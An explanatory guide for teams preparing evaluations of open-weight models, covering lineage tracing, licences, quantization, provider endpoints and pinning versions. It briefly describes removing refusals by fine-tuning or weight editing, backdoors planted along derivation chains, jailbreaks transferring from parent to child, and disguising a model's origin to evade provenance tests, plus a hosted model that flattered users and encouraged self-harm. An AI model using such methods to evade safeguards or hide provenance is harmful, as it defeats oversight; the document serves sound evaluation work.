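# Reviewing open-weight models before an evaluation: lineage, licence, refusal evidence, quantization and pinned identifiers

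## What an open-weight model is, and what a review has to establish

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places such models somewhere past the middle of a range from closed to open. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models that outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface. At the open end, developers publish the weights, training code and data, and set no limits on use. Users can download and run open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, but lack what they would need to repeat the training. The report therefore distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source",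 though people often mix the two in everyday use.

Researchers, companies and governments test these models with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with results they score and compare. In the review, which comes before testing, a team has to choose its models and make sure they will stay the same until the last result is in. The practice around such reviews is new. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide that ran until March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in its *Best Practice* (2026), which addresses outside evaluators. It covers automated tests of capability and not tests of refusal,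 but its advice on how a model reaches the evaluator applies to both.

### From a name to a reply

Suppose an evaluator sends one question to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Producing an answer takes several steps, and the model's name determines few of them.

A review must first establish which checkpoint, or particular saved set of weights, a model's name refers to. Developers often publish several checkpoints under similar names: a version that has only learned to continue text, another with further training (fine-tuning) to follow instructions, and a corrected release some months later. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the family (such as DeepSeek), the named variant (an instruction-following or dated release) and the checkpoint, and says that a claim about a checkpoint needs evidence about the exact weights.

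A checkpoint is stored as files at a particular precision. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, which saves memory and changes the values slightly, so one checkpoint can have many builds. The weights come with a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. The weights and these files together make up the artifact, which is what a computer runs.

The chat template turns the conversation into the exact text that the model receives, with special markers to show who is speaking. The tokenizer then splits that text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct needs a marker before and after each user message, whereas Zephyr-7B needs a label at the start of every turn. According to the guide, such models have "drastically worse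 performance" with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. A duplicated start-of-text marker can also lower the quality of the output. The model still returns text in all these cases, so a reader of the scores could easily mistake a formatting fault for a weak model.

An inference engine is the program that loads the weights into memory, works out how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Sampling settings such as temperature govern how often it picks something other than the most probable token. Even at temperature zero, where it should always pick the most probable token, replies can vary from run to run. The International Network names batching as one cause. The engine processes many users' requests together, and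 the makeup of the batch can change the result.

An evaluator with enough hardware controls every one of these layers. Many models are too large for that, so the team buys access from a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines. The provider's service for one model is called an endpoint, and it has its own precision, engine, settings and context length (the limit on the length of text). A provider can also put a safety filter in front of the model, so a refusal may come from the filter rather than the weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that filters of this kind blocked its investigators' requests when they sent logs of an attack to commercial hosted models after a break-in. The investigators moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model on their own infrastructure.

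A router may also stand between the evaluator and several providers. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation, the service picks a provider at random for each request, favouring those that rank highest on recent price, speed and reliability. Two questions from one test can therefore go to different companies. By default, a provider that does not support one of the evaluator's settings may still receive the request and ignore the setting. Naming the provider does not always identify a single endpoint either. DeepInfra, for example, offers Gemma 4 31B through both an 8-bit endpoint and one labelled "turbo".

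### How many services share a name

A small count gives an idea of the scale. Take a model with 2 published checkpoints, each available at 3 precisions, and 5 providers that offer all of them:

2 checkpoints × 3 precisions × 5 providers = 30 possible services under one name.

If each provider also offers a short and a long context length, the count doubles to 60. In practice, few providers offer every combination, but the factors can be larger than in this example. Li and colleagues counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a measurement and routing service, in the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. OpenRouter has twelve labels for precision, including "unknown", and some of them overlap.

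Li and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. What a customer uses, they argue, is a service object

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t),

where v is the variant or checkpoint label, p the provider, π the protocol (the format of requests and replies), W the context length, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. The last term has the largest consequence for evaluators, because it makes the same endpoint on two dates two different objects. Price, on the other hand, hardly matters to a test score, and precision, which has no term of its own in the definition, matters a good deal.

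This evidence is limited, as it comes from employees of the company behind AI Ping and draws on a sample of its traffic. The data cover cost, speed, context and error handling, and the researchers acknowledge that they support much weaker conclusions about whether different providers' answers are equally good. The thirty services in the example might therefore answer almost identically, but the evaluator cannot tell from the name whether they do.

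### The evaluation window

An evaluation window is a fixed period in which a team evaluates an unchanged set of models so that it can compare the results.

A team gives a hosted model 200 questions at the start of March, and the model answers 142 correctly, or 71%. Three weeks later the team tests a second model, which scores 69%, and reruns the first as a check. This time the first model answers 132 correctly, or 66%, and repeated trials show that chance does not explain the drop. The provider may have pointed the name at a newer checkpoint or replaced a 16-bit build with an 8-bit one, or the router may have started sending more requests to another company with a faulty chat template. Any of these changes could account for the ten lost answers, but the team recorded only the model's name, so it cannot tell which one happened. It also cannot go back and test the original service, which may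 no longer exist.

The five-point drop also spoils the comparison the team set out to make, because the second model is worse than the first model was in early March but better than it was in late March. Better records would have helped explain the drop, but the two scores would still have come from different versions of the first model. To make the comparison, the team has to keep the first model unchanged while it tests the second.

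On compar:IA, a public site, the French government collects French-language prompts and people's preferences between models' answers. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the open-weight models on the site at first ran without a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, while proprietary models usually came with one. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage. The issue became obvious when the team added Chocolatine, a model that needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. The site later made its policy more consistent, but older votes may still reflect the earlier one. The paper also reports that some providers may have served builds at 8 bits or lower without saying so. It presents both as possible distortions, and for past votes there is no easy way to separate a model's quality from the conditions under which it ran.

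*Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, distinguishes changes in four places: the model, its configuration (system prompt, sampling settings, moderation), the surrounding pipeline (such as a search index) and the evaluation itself (such as a patched scoring script or a replaced automated judge). All four have to stay fixed during an evaluation window. The review covers the model and its configuration because they are the parts most likely to be controlled by someone else.

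The International Network warns that quantization, engine bugs, wrong chat templates and provider-side changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in aggregate results. It advises evaluators to run a small exploratory set first, compare the results with published scores and investigate large gaps. They should also log the model version, provider and all relevant settings with every run.

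If the team uses a window, newer releases may have overtaken the models it tested by the time it publishes. This matters less than it seems to, because results for an older version remain useful for as long as people run it. In the AI Ping sample, customers kept using Qwen2.5-72B after later Qwen releases had appeared.

### The questions of the review

The layers between name and reply, and the need to hold them still, lead to five questions.

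1. What did its makers build this model from? A team that skips this may count two close relatives as independent models, or test a stranger's altered copy in the belief that it is the original.
2. May the team use it in this way? If the licence forbids the planned use, the team may find out only when the results are ready to publish.
3. What have others measured about it, in refusals and in capabilities? Without that knowledge the team may pick a model that declines half of the tasks or cannot do them, and it has no published figure against which to check its own setup.
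4. Is the copy that the team will use the copy that others measured? If it is not, the published figures describe a different build, and the team may rely on safety or skill that its own copy lacks.
5. Can the team hold it fixed for the whole window? If not, the scores can move for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

Other institutions ask similar questions for different purposes. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a checklist for people who want to use such models with university data or connect them to its systems. It tells them to identify the publisher and base model, read the licence, compare file hashes with the original repository, record the exact version and avoid references that automatically point to the latest one. Approval also requires a "yes" to three questions, the first of which is whether the user can trace where the model came from and what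 data it was trained on. Read strictly, that would rule out most open-weight models, because their developers do not release the data. A university protecting confidential records has reason to be that strict, but an evaluator studying how a model behaves can more often note the gap and carry on. The Oxford checks mostly concern downloaded files, whereas the fourth question is most pressing for teams that never hold the files.

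### Why open weights make the review possible, and necessary

With a closed model, an outsider would have to take most of these answers on trust. Open weights come as files, so a team can read the configuration and the chat template, run the same checkpoint at two precisions, and compute a hash of each file, a short string that in practice changes if any part of the file changes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists more open research and testing among the main benefits of these models, and points to the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1.

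The same freedom lets anyone alter the files and publish them again. One person fine-tunes a model, another merges the result with a second model, and a third quantizes it and uploads it under a name similar to the original. Casper and colleagues describe many such stages, often spread across several jurisdictions. A single participant can introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They also note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An evaluator who unknowingly measured refusals on one of these would learn about the alteration and very little about the developer's model.

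Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Casper and colleagues treat this as a risk. They contrast OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with its hosted GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. But this also helps evaluators, because the developer cannot change a downloaded copy overnight, as it can a hosted one.

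Hashes let an evaluator check whether model files have changed after a security breach upstream. In July 2026, intruders at Hugging Face obtained credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, and an evaluator with hashes from before July could confirm this for its own models without relying on the company's investigation. A match would show that the files had not changed, but not that they were sound to begin with. A team that uses a hosted endpoint has no files to hash, so it has to rely on what the provider discloses and on the model's responses.

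## Lineage: finding out what a model was made from

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models its developers built it from. Training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so many developers start with weights someone else has published and modify them. The model they start from is called the base model, or parent, and the new model is its child. A child can also become a parent, so the chain often has several links.

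*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived if it reuses another model's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. OpenLLaMA, for example, has matrices of the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently, so neither model is derived from the other.

### Kinds of derivation

Fine-tuning trains a parent model further on a relatively small set of examples, usually to teach it a task or a way of answering. Developers can update all the weights, or train a small add-on (an adapter, such as LoRA) and merge it into the parent's weights afterwards. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the parent's knowledge and many of its weaknesses.

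In continued pretraining, developers keep training a model to predict the next token, using a large body of new text. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training a Llama 2 model further, mostly on code. The resulting model can be far better than its parent in the new field. A related technique, upcycling, turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Developers copy parts of the parent into several parallel "experts" and then resume training. Alibaba's Qwen team upcycled Qwen-1.8B into Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B.

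Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually derived from the same base model, with little or no training afterwards. Monarch-7B, for instance, mixes three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. A merged model can inherit a flaw from any of its parent models, and the person who merged them may never have tested for that flaw.

Quantization changes no knowledge on purpose, and nearly everything passes to the child, apart from whatever the rounding of the weights damages.

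In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student picks up the teacher's behaviour but none of its weights. The student's weights may start as random numbers or come from a third model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got its weights from a Qwen model and its training examples from DeepSeek-R1, so an evaluator has reason to expect traits of both.

People also alter models to stop them refusing, either by fine-tuning the parent on examples of compliance or by editing its weights directly to suppress the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. The child keeps most of the parent's skills but refuses much less often. Uploaders often put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name, but they are not required to.

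### Why an evaluator needs to know

Fine-tuned models inherit vulnerabilities from their parent models. Attackers can use a computer to search for text that makes a model comply with requests it would normally decline. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that such attacks transfer better to a fine-tuned model when they are developed on its pretrained parent rather than on an unrelated model. An evaluator who knows the parent can therefore start with attacks that already work against it. Knowing the parent can also help with defence. The same paper mentions a method for detecting backdoors that performs worse without the base model's weights.

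Related models are also poor independent test subjects. Suppose a team tries an attack on eight models and it succeeds on six, or 75%. Five of the eight turn out to be fine-tunes of one base, and the attack worked on all five. The other three each have their own base, and the attack worked on one of them. Counted by base, the attack succeeded on two of four, or 50%, and the team has four pieces of evidence, not eight. Counting by base overcorrects a little, since fine-tunes of the same base can differ, but counting every model separately errs by more. Thakur and Khoury (2026) apply the same reasoning to their own statistics in *Training Leaves Traces*, where the effective sample size depends on the number of independent roots, not the number of pairs.

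A parent's published results may not describe the child, even when their weights are almost identical. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, and the cosine similarity between their weights is 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But the parent continues text while the child follows instructions, so the refusal rate of one can't be used to estimate the other's.

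### What the public record offers

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, where each can have a model card, a text file that describes it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, an uploader can name the parent in a field called base_model, or list several parents for a merge. The site infers only the type of relationship (fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge), and only if the uploader hasn't specified it. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the base_model field is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it.

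Many uploaders leave this field empty. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026, and cites an earlier study, the Model Atlas, which found that over 60% of models have no documented parent. An empty field is therefore common and not a sign of bad faith. A wrong entry may also be innocent, since people re-upload other people's models and copy the card along with the files.

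Longpre and colleagues worked around the gaps by paying trained annotators to read the cards, papers and code repositories of 2,875 heavily downloaded models. Together, these models account for about half of all downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. Weighted by downloads, supervised fine-tuning was the most common kind of derivation, at 21%, followed by continued pretraining at 16% and quantization at 4%. Models with two or more rounds of derivation accounted for 7%. These figures include image and speech models, and the quantization share is probably out of date, because quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025. A reviewer can apply the annotators' method to a handful of candidates in an afternoon. If the documents omit the lineage or are hard to believe, the reviewer can examine the weights next.

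### Comparing weights, step by step

Models trained separately from scratch start with different random weights and end up with unrelated ones, even if they use the same architecture and similar data. A child model starts with its parent's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them very little, so the two models' weights stay similar. Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool, modelDNA, that looks for this similarity.

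modelDNA first downloads a sample of the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, which fills about 15 GB, it downloads only 100–300 MB, which takes about two minutes and needs no graphics processor. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers (524,288 in total) from each large matrix. The positions depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, not its contents, so the tool reads two models of the same shape at the same places. It then computes four kinds of signal.

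The main one is a curve of standard deviations. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has four matrices, called query, key, value and output, that govern how the model draws on earlier tokens. For one of these matrices M in layer l, the tool computes

σ_l = std(M_l),

which measures how widely the weights in that matrix spread around their average. Doing this for every layer gives a curve from the bottom of the model to the top. The tool rescales the curves of two models to the same average and spread and calculates their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed this measure. They found that the curves of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which NVIDIA fine-tuned from a Llama model, were still virtually identical to those of its parent.

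Cosine similarity compares the sampled weights one by one. For two lists of weights a and b,

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

If a parent model has the weights (0.20, −0.10, 0.40) and its child has (0.21, −0.09, 0.39), their dot product is 0.207 and the product of their lengths is 0.2071, so their cosine similarity is 0.999. An unrelated model with the weights (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20) scores 0.06 against the same parent. With only three weights, an unrelated model could easily score higher by chance, but with half a million its score is rarely more than a few thousandths from zero.

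Cosine similarity therefore works very well on ordinary copies. Bin Adil and Aamir read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB, 4-bit build of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and converted the sampled numbers back to full precision. The build's cosine similarity was 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

A third signal compares the small lists of scaling factors and offsets that sit between the large matrices. The last compares spectra, the sets of singular values that measure how much each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Singular values stay the same when the rows are shuffled or the matrix is rotated, changes that would ruin a position-by-position comparison. modelDNA keeps the 32 largest singular values from every fourth layer.

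The tool then turns the four average similarities s₁ to s₄ into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄)),

where b and the weights w come from a calibration on artificial families of small models. No w can be negative, so greater similarity never counts against descent. If the tool cannot compute a signal, for example because the matrices have different shapes, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs.

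A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match, and between 0.50 and 0.90 the tool reports a family resemblance that it cannot resolve. It also reports a tie if two candidates from one family score within 0.03 of each other, as happens when a fine-tune matches both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3. Bin Adil and Aamir accept more missed matches to reduce false ones, because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make.

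modelDNA can estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents. If y holds the sampled weights of the merged model and xᵢ those of its parents, then y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, and the tool looks for the proportions αᵢ that fit best and add up to 1. For Monarch-7B it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the published figures. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing, the method divides its share among more distant ancestors.

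Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose publishers had documented their parentage, with 8 candidate bases. Two of the models were special cases and were not scored. The tool matched the other 13 to the right parent, with probabilities of at least 0.94, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The highest-scoring unrelated pair, at 0.66, falls in the unresolved band, although the paper describes that band as empty. With samples this small, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence), and the tool could be missing one derived model in five. These limits are optimistic because many of the pairs share a model.

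SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers because its makers built it by stacking parts of a 32-layer model. The tool returned no match for it and reported the difference in layers. It also abstained on a copy in GPTQ, a packed 4-bit format it cannot read, though it still ranked the right parent first. Rounding to 4 bits or below changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, so a reviewer can be confident of the parent and still not know whether somebody retrained the model before quantizing it, which may be what matters most for refusals.

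### When only the outputs are available

A team that rents a model through an endpoint has no weights to compare. It can still send the suspect and a possible parent the same prompts and count how often they agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They use short random prompts without an obvious continuation, since any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", and compare only the next token. For T prompts, the agreement between a candidate parent f and a suspect g is

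μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T.

No fixed level of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are certainly not its ancestors. The candidate ancestor has to agree with the suspect more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

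Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives z = 5.1, which would almost never happen by chance. If the closest control had agreed on 400, z would be only 0.9 and the difference would not be significant. Each additional control adds another chance of a lucky result, so the method uses a stricter threshold. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

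The researchers tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the relationships the test reported, 90–95% were real (its precision), and it found 80–90% of those that existed (its recall). More prompts improved recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up weak resemblances between models that only had similar training. Precision also depended heavily on the controls, and with four randomly chosen ones it fell below 10% on the more varied of the two collections. If all the controls are general-purpose models, a coding model will look like the child of any other coding model. Precision was close to 100% when the researchers tested one named parent instead of searching for an unknown one, which helps reviewers because they mostly want to check a claim on a model card.

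Several methods from 2026 improve on this. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the parent reliably gives an unusual wrong answer. A model's descendants tend to repeat its unusual mistakes, while correct answers are little evidence of descent because any good model gives them. On 40 such questions, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched its parent, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 39, while Qwen3-1.7B, which is unrelated despite its name, matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the gap narrowed to 32 against 21. Across 770 pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of relatives while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated pairs, and it did substantially better than four earlier methods, including the agreement test. Building the questions requires the parent's token probabilities, which are available if the parent has open weights.

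A model can also have several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single one. With 2 true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average. Given enough prompts, the method has a mathematical guarantee that limits the chance of leaving out a true ancestor, but it has no comparable guarantee against including models that aren't ancestors.

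None of these scores shows which model was derived from which, because agreement is the same in both directions. Release dates often answer that question. When they do not, Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on, and that models derived from it inherit this tendency. Their method picked the right parent for 74% of models in small family trees, where the chance of guessing correctly was about 17% in most cases. But it needs token probabilities from the model under investigation and a list of every task used in the fine-tuning. The 74% result also used the actual training examples, which few outside evaluators will see.

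### Two disputed cases

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper by Yoon and colleagues, who argued that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' standard-deviation curves correlated at 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found a close resemblance in the feed-forward matrices, the other main part of each layer. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, adds that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

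Huawei denied it the next day. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code in accordance with the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. That would explain the copyright notice without implying that the weights were copied. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

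The correlation of 0.927 is real evidence, but weaker than it sounds. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so two smooth curves can match well by accident. Comparing the result with the range for other pairs is meant to guard against this, but Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, only slightly below that of the disputed pair. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later examined the measure in a study of over 110 pairs. The measure gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different sizes of one series. The two disputed models also use different tokenizers. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the affected parts with random numbers, but they don't test this.

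The resemblance is hard to explain if the models have nothing in common, but it does not prove that Huawei started from Qwen's weights. Both companies published their weights, so outsiders can compare the models in other ways. An evaluator can avoid counting the two as independent without settling the dispute.

The company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5, and the only evidence of the model's lineage comes from its answers. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word replies to 96 requests, such as "Name a sound", and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Palmyra X5 and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B Instruct were each other's closest match. Palmyra X5's answers were typically about ten times as probable under the Qwen model's answer profile as under the next candidate's, a margin of 2.3 nats per question. In a separate study by Bruckner,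 the two models' answers differed about as much as two halves of a single model's answers.

Parikh cautions that being each other's nearest neighbour does not prove descent. The models might answer alike because Writer fine-tuned Qwen3, because it trained on Qwen3's outputs, or because both models learned from similar data. A one-line question to Palmyra X5 also uses 243 input tokens, against 12 for GPT-4o, so some hidden text probably precedes the user's message and may influence the answers. Writer names Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the base for its next model, Palmyra x6. That shows the company builds on other developers' open weights, but it is not evidence of which ones, if any, it used for X5.

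### Where the methods fail

Comparing weights can miss distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, students trained from fresh weights scored as unrelated to the teachers they imitated. That is correct by the definition of descent, but it may still mislead an evaluator who wants independent test subjects, because student and teacher can share the same unwanted behaviour. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects distillation using the student's weights and access to the teacher, but it was tested only on image models. For language models, comparing outputs is the better option, but it cannot distinguish a distilled student from a child that inherited the teacher's weights.

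Someone can also deliberately hide a model's origin. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer, with matching changes to the matrices on either side, moves the weights to new positions without changing any output, so cosine similarity falls sharply. Thakur and Khoury multiply these matrices together to cancel the reordering. Their score did not change under such disguises, while simpler comparisons weakened or failed. But their controlled tests used small models, and the method requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that someone willing to retrain the model at scale could defeat their tool. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade their output tests.

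Comparing a model with more candidates raises the chance of a false match. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, as Stemma does at its reported setting, and a reviewer compares one model with 50 unrelated candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. It is safer to test the parent named on the card first, and to treat a match from a broad search as a lead to check by another method. A published accusation can start a legal dispute or cause a company to withdraw a sound product. For that reason, Bin Adil and Aamir describe their results as "statistically consistent with derivation", and an evaluator should claim no more than that.

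### What to record

For each model, the reviewer should record the claimed parent, the evidence and the degree of confidence. The claim needs its source and date, because anyone with write access to a model card can change it. The evidence should include the method and its version, the candidates and controls, and the scores of unrelated pairs next to the score in question. The reviewer can best express confidence in words, stating what doubt remains. Licence terms can change along a lineage, so the record should go back to the earliest ancestor the reviewer can identify.

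| Model | Claimed parent | Evidence | Confidence, and how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build of Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Cosine similarity of 0.998 with the parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model | High for the parent. Check refusals separately, since a light fine-tune could look the same. |
| Pangu Pro MoE | None: Huawei says it trained the model itself | Curves correlate at 0.927 with Qwen2.5-14B; most other pairs 0.3–0.7 | Disputed. Do not count it and Qwen2.5-14B as independent. |
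| Palmyra X5 | None named | Nearest neighbour of Qwen3 235B in one-word answers, and the reverse | Unresolved. Report results with and without it if Qwen3 235B is also in the set. |

"Unknown" is an acceptable entry for the parent. A team can still evaluate the model, as long as the team does not use refusal or capability figures from a parent it has only guessed at.

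## Licence: what the terms allow an evaluator to do

A developer uses a licence to set out what other people may do with a model and on what conditions. A base model's conditions can also apply to models derived from it, so a reviewer who has traced a model's lineage often has several licences to read.

### The main kinds of terms

Many developers use permissive licences written for software. Under the MIT licence, anyone may use, copy, change, publish and sell the work, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the permission text. Apache 2.0 has a few more conditions. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. Apache 2.0 also grants users rights to the contributors' patents, which they lose if they bring a patent suit over the work. Neither licence limits what people can use a model for. *Anatomy of a Machine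 Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that permissive licences, chiefly these two, make up over 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a *Modified MIT License*, which adds a condition for large businesses. Commercial products that use the model or a derivative work must prominently display "Kimi K2" in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether this would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained another model on that dataset. Duan also asked how anyone would count the users, since the licence allows sublicensing.

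Google and Meta wrote custom licences for Gemma and Llama that forbid listed uses and require anyone who passes on a copy to attach notices. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) also requires anyone who distributes the model to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their agreement with the recipient.

A reviewer cannot infer the licence from the family name alone, because developers change terms between generations. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced on 2 April 2026 that Gemma 4 would be the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, but the custom terms still cover earlier Gemma models. Moonshot's terms became more restrictive. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the company stopped calling its licence "modified MIT" when it released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and consistently describes the model as open-weight, not open source. The licence in Moonshot AI's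 *Kimi-K3* repository keeps the display condition and adds one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

| Terms | Limits on purpose | Duties when passing on a copy | Limits by size or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright and permission notices | None |
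| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, mark changed files, keep notices | None |
| Kimi K2 | None | As MIT | Large commercial products must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | Use must be lawful | As MIT | As Kimi K2, plus a separate agreement for large sellers of model access |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Prohibited Use Policy | Include the terms and a notice, mark changed files, pass on the restrictions | None |
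| Llama 4 | Acceptable Use Policy | Include a notice file | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users; no multimodal rights for people and companies based in the EU |

### Whether the terms allow safety testing

A refusal test sends a model harmful requests, and a jailbreak test tries to get round its safeguards. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow both, but the terms for older Gemma models may not. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters" and bars users from intentionally getting the model to break the policy. It has no general exemption for research, only an exception for scientific work that concerns sexually explicit content.

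Read literally, this clause forbids a jailbreak test even on a sealed machine. It gives jailbreak attempts themselves as examples of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", which weakens the argument that a controlled experiment is none of these. A plain refusal test is easier to defend, because the team sends the requests as written and doesn't try to defeat a safeguard. But if the model complies, it has still produced content that the policy forbids. The clause is probably deliberate, since Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* contains the same sentence for its medical models.

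A breach could also leave a team unable to rerun its own tests, because Google may end the agreement, and the team must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. A team that wants to jailbreak an older Gemma should first get Google's written permission, or use Gemma 4 if the study does not need an older version.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to interact with outside tools or models "designed to generate unlawful content". Some red teams use a second model, trained to write harmful prompts, as the attacker. It is unclear whether Meta meant to cover this, so a team that relies on such an attacker should ask Meta.

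### Outputs, copies and access

Evaluators often keep a model's answers and train something on them, such as a small classifier that labels refusals. Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, but its definition of a derivative includes a model trained on those outputs "to perform similarly to Gemma". A student model that imitates Gemma's answers is therefore subject to all the duties that apply to derivatives, even though it contains none of Gemma's weights. A refusal classifier probably is not a derivative, because it performs a different task. Meta's Llama 2 licence goes further and bans the use of outputs to improve any other large language model. Later Llama generations have their own licences, so the reviewer needs to know which generation a model descends from.

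A team may want to publish the quantized copy it tested so that others can repeat the work. With an MIT or Apache model, it only needs to include the original notices and, for Apache, the licence and a statement of changes. With an older Gemma model, it also has to pass on the agreement and the use restrictions. None of these duties apply if the team runs the copy privately, but Google's definition of distribution includes access over a network. A team that lets a partner university query its Gemma 3 server is therefore distributing the model and needs to give the university the terms.

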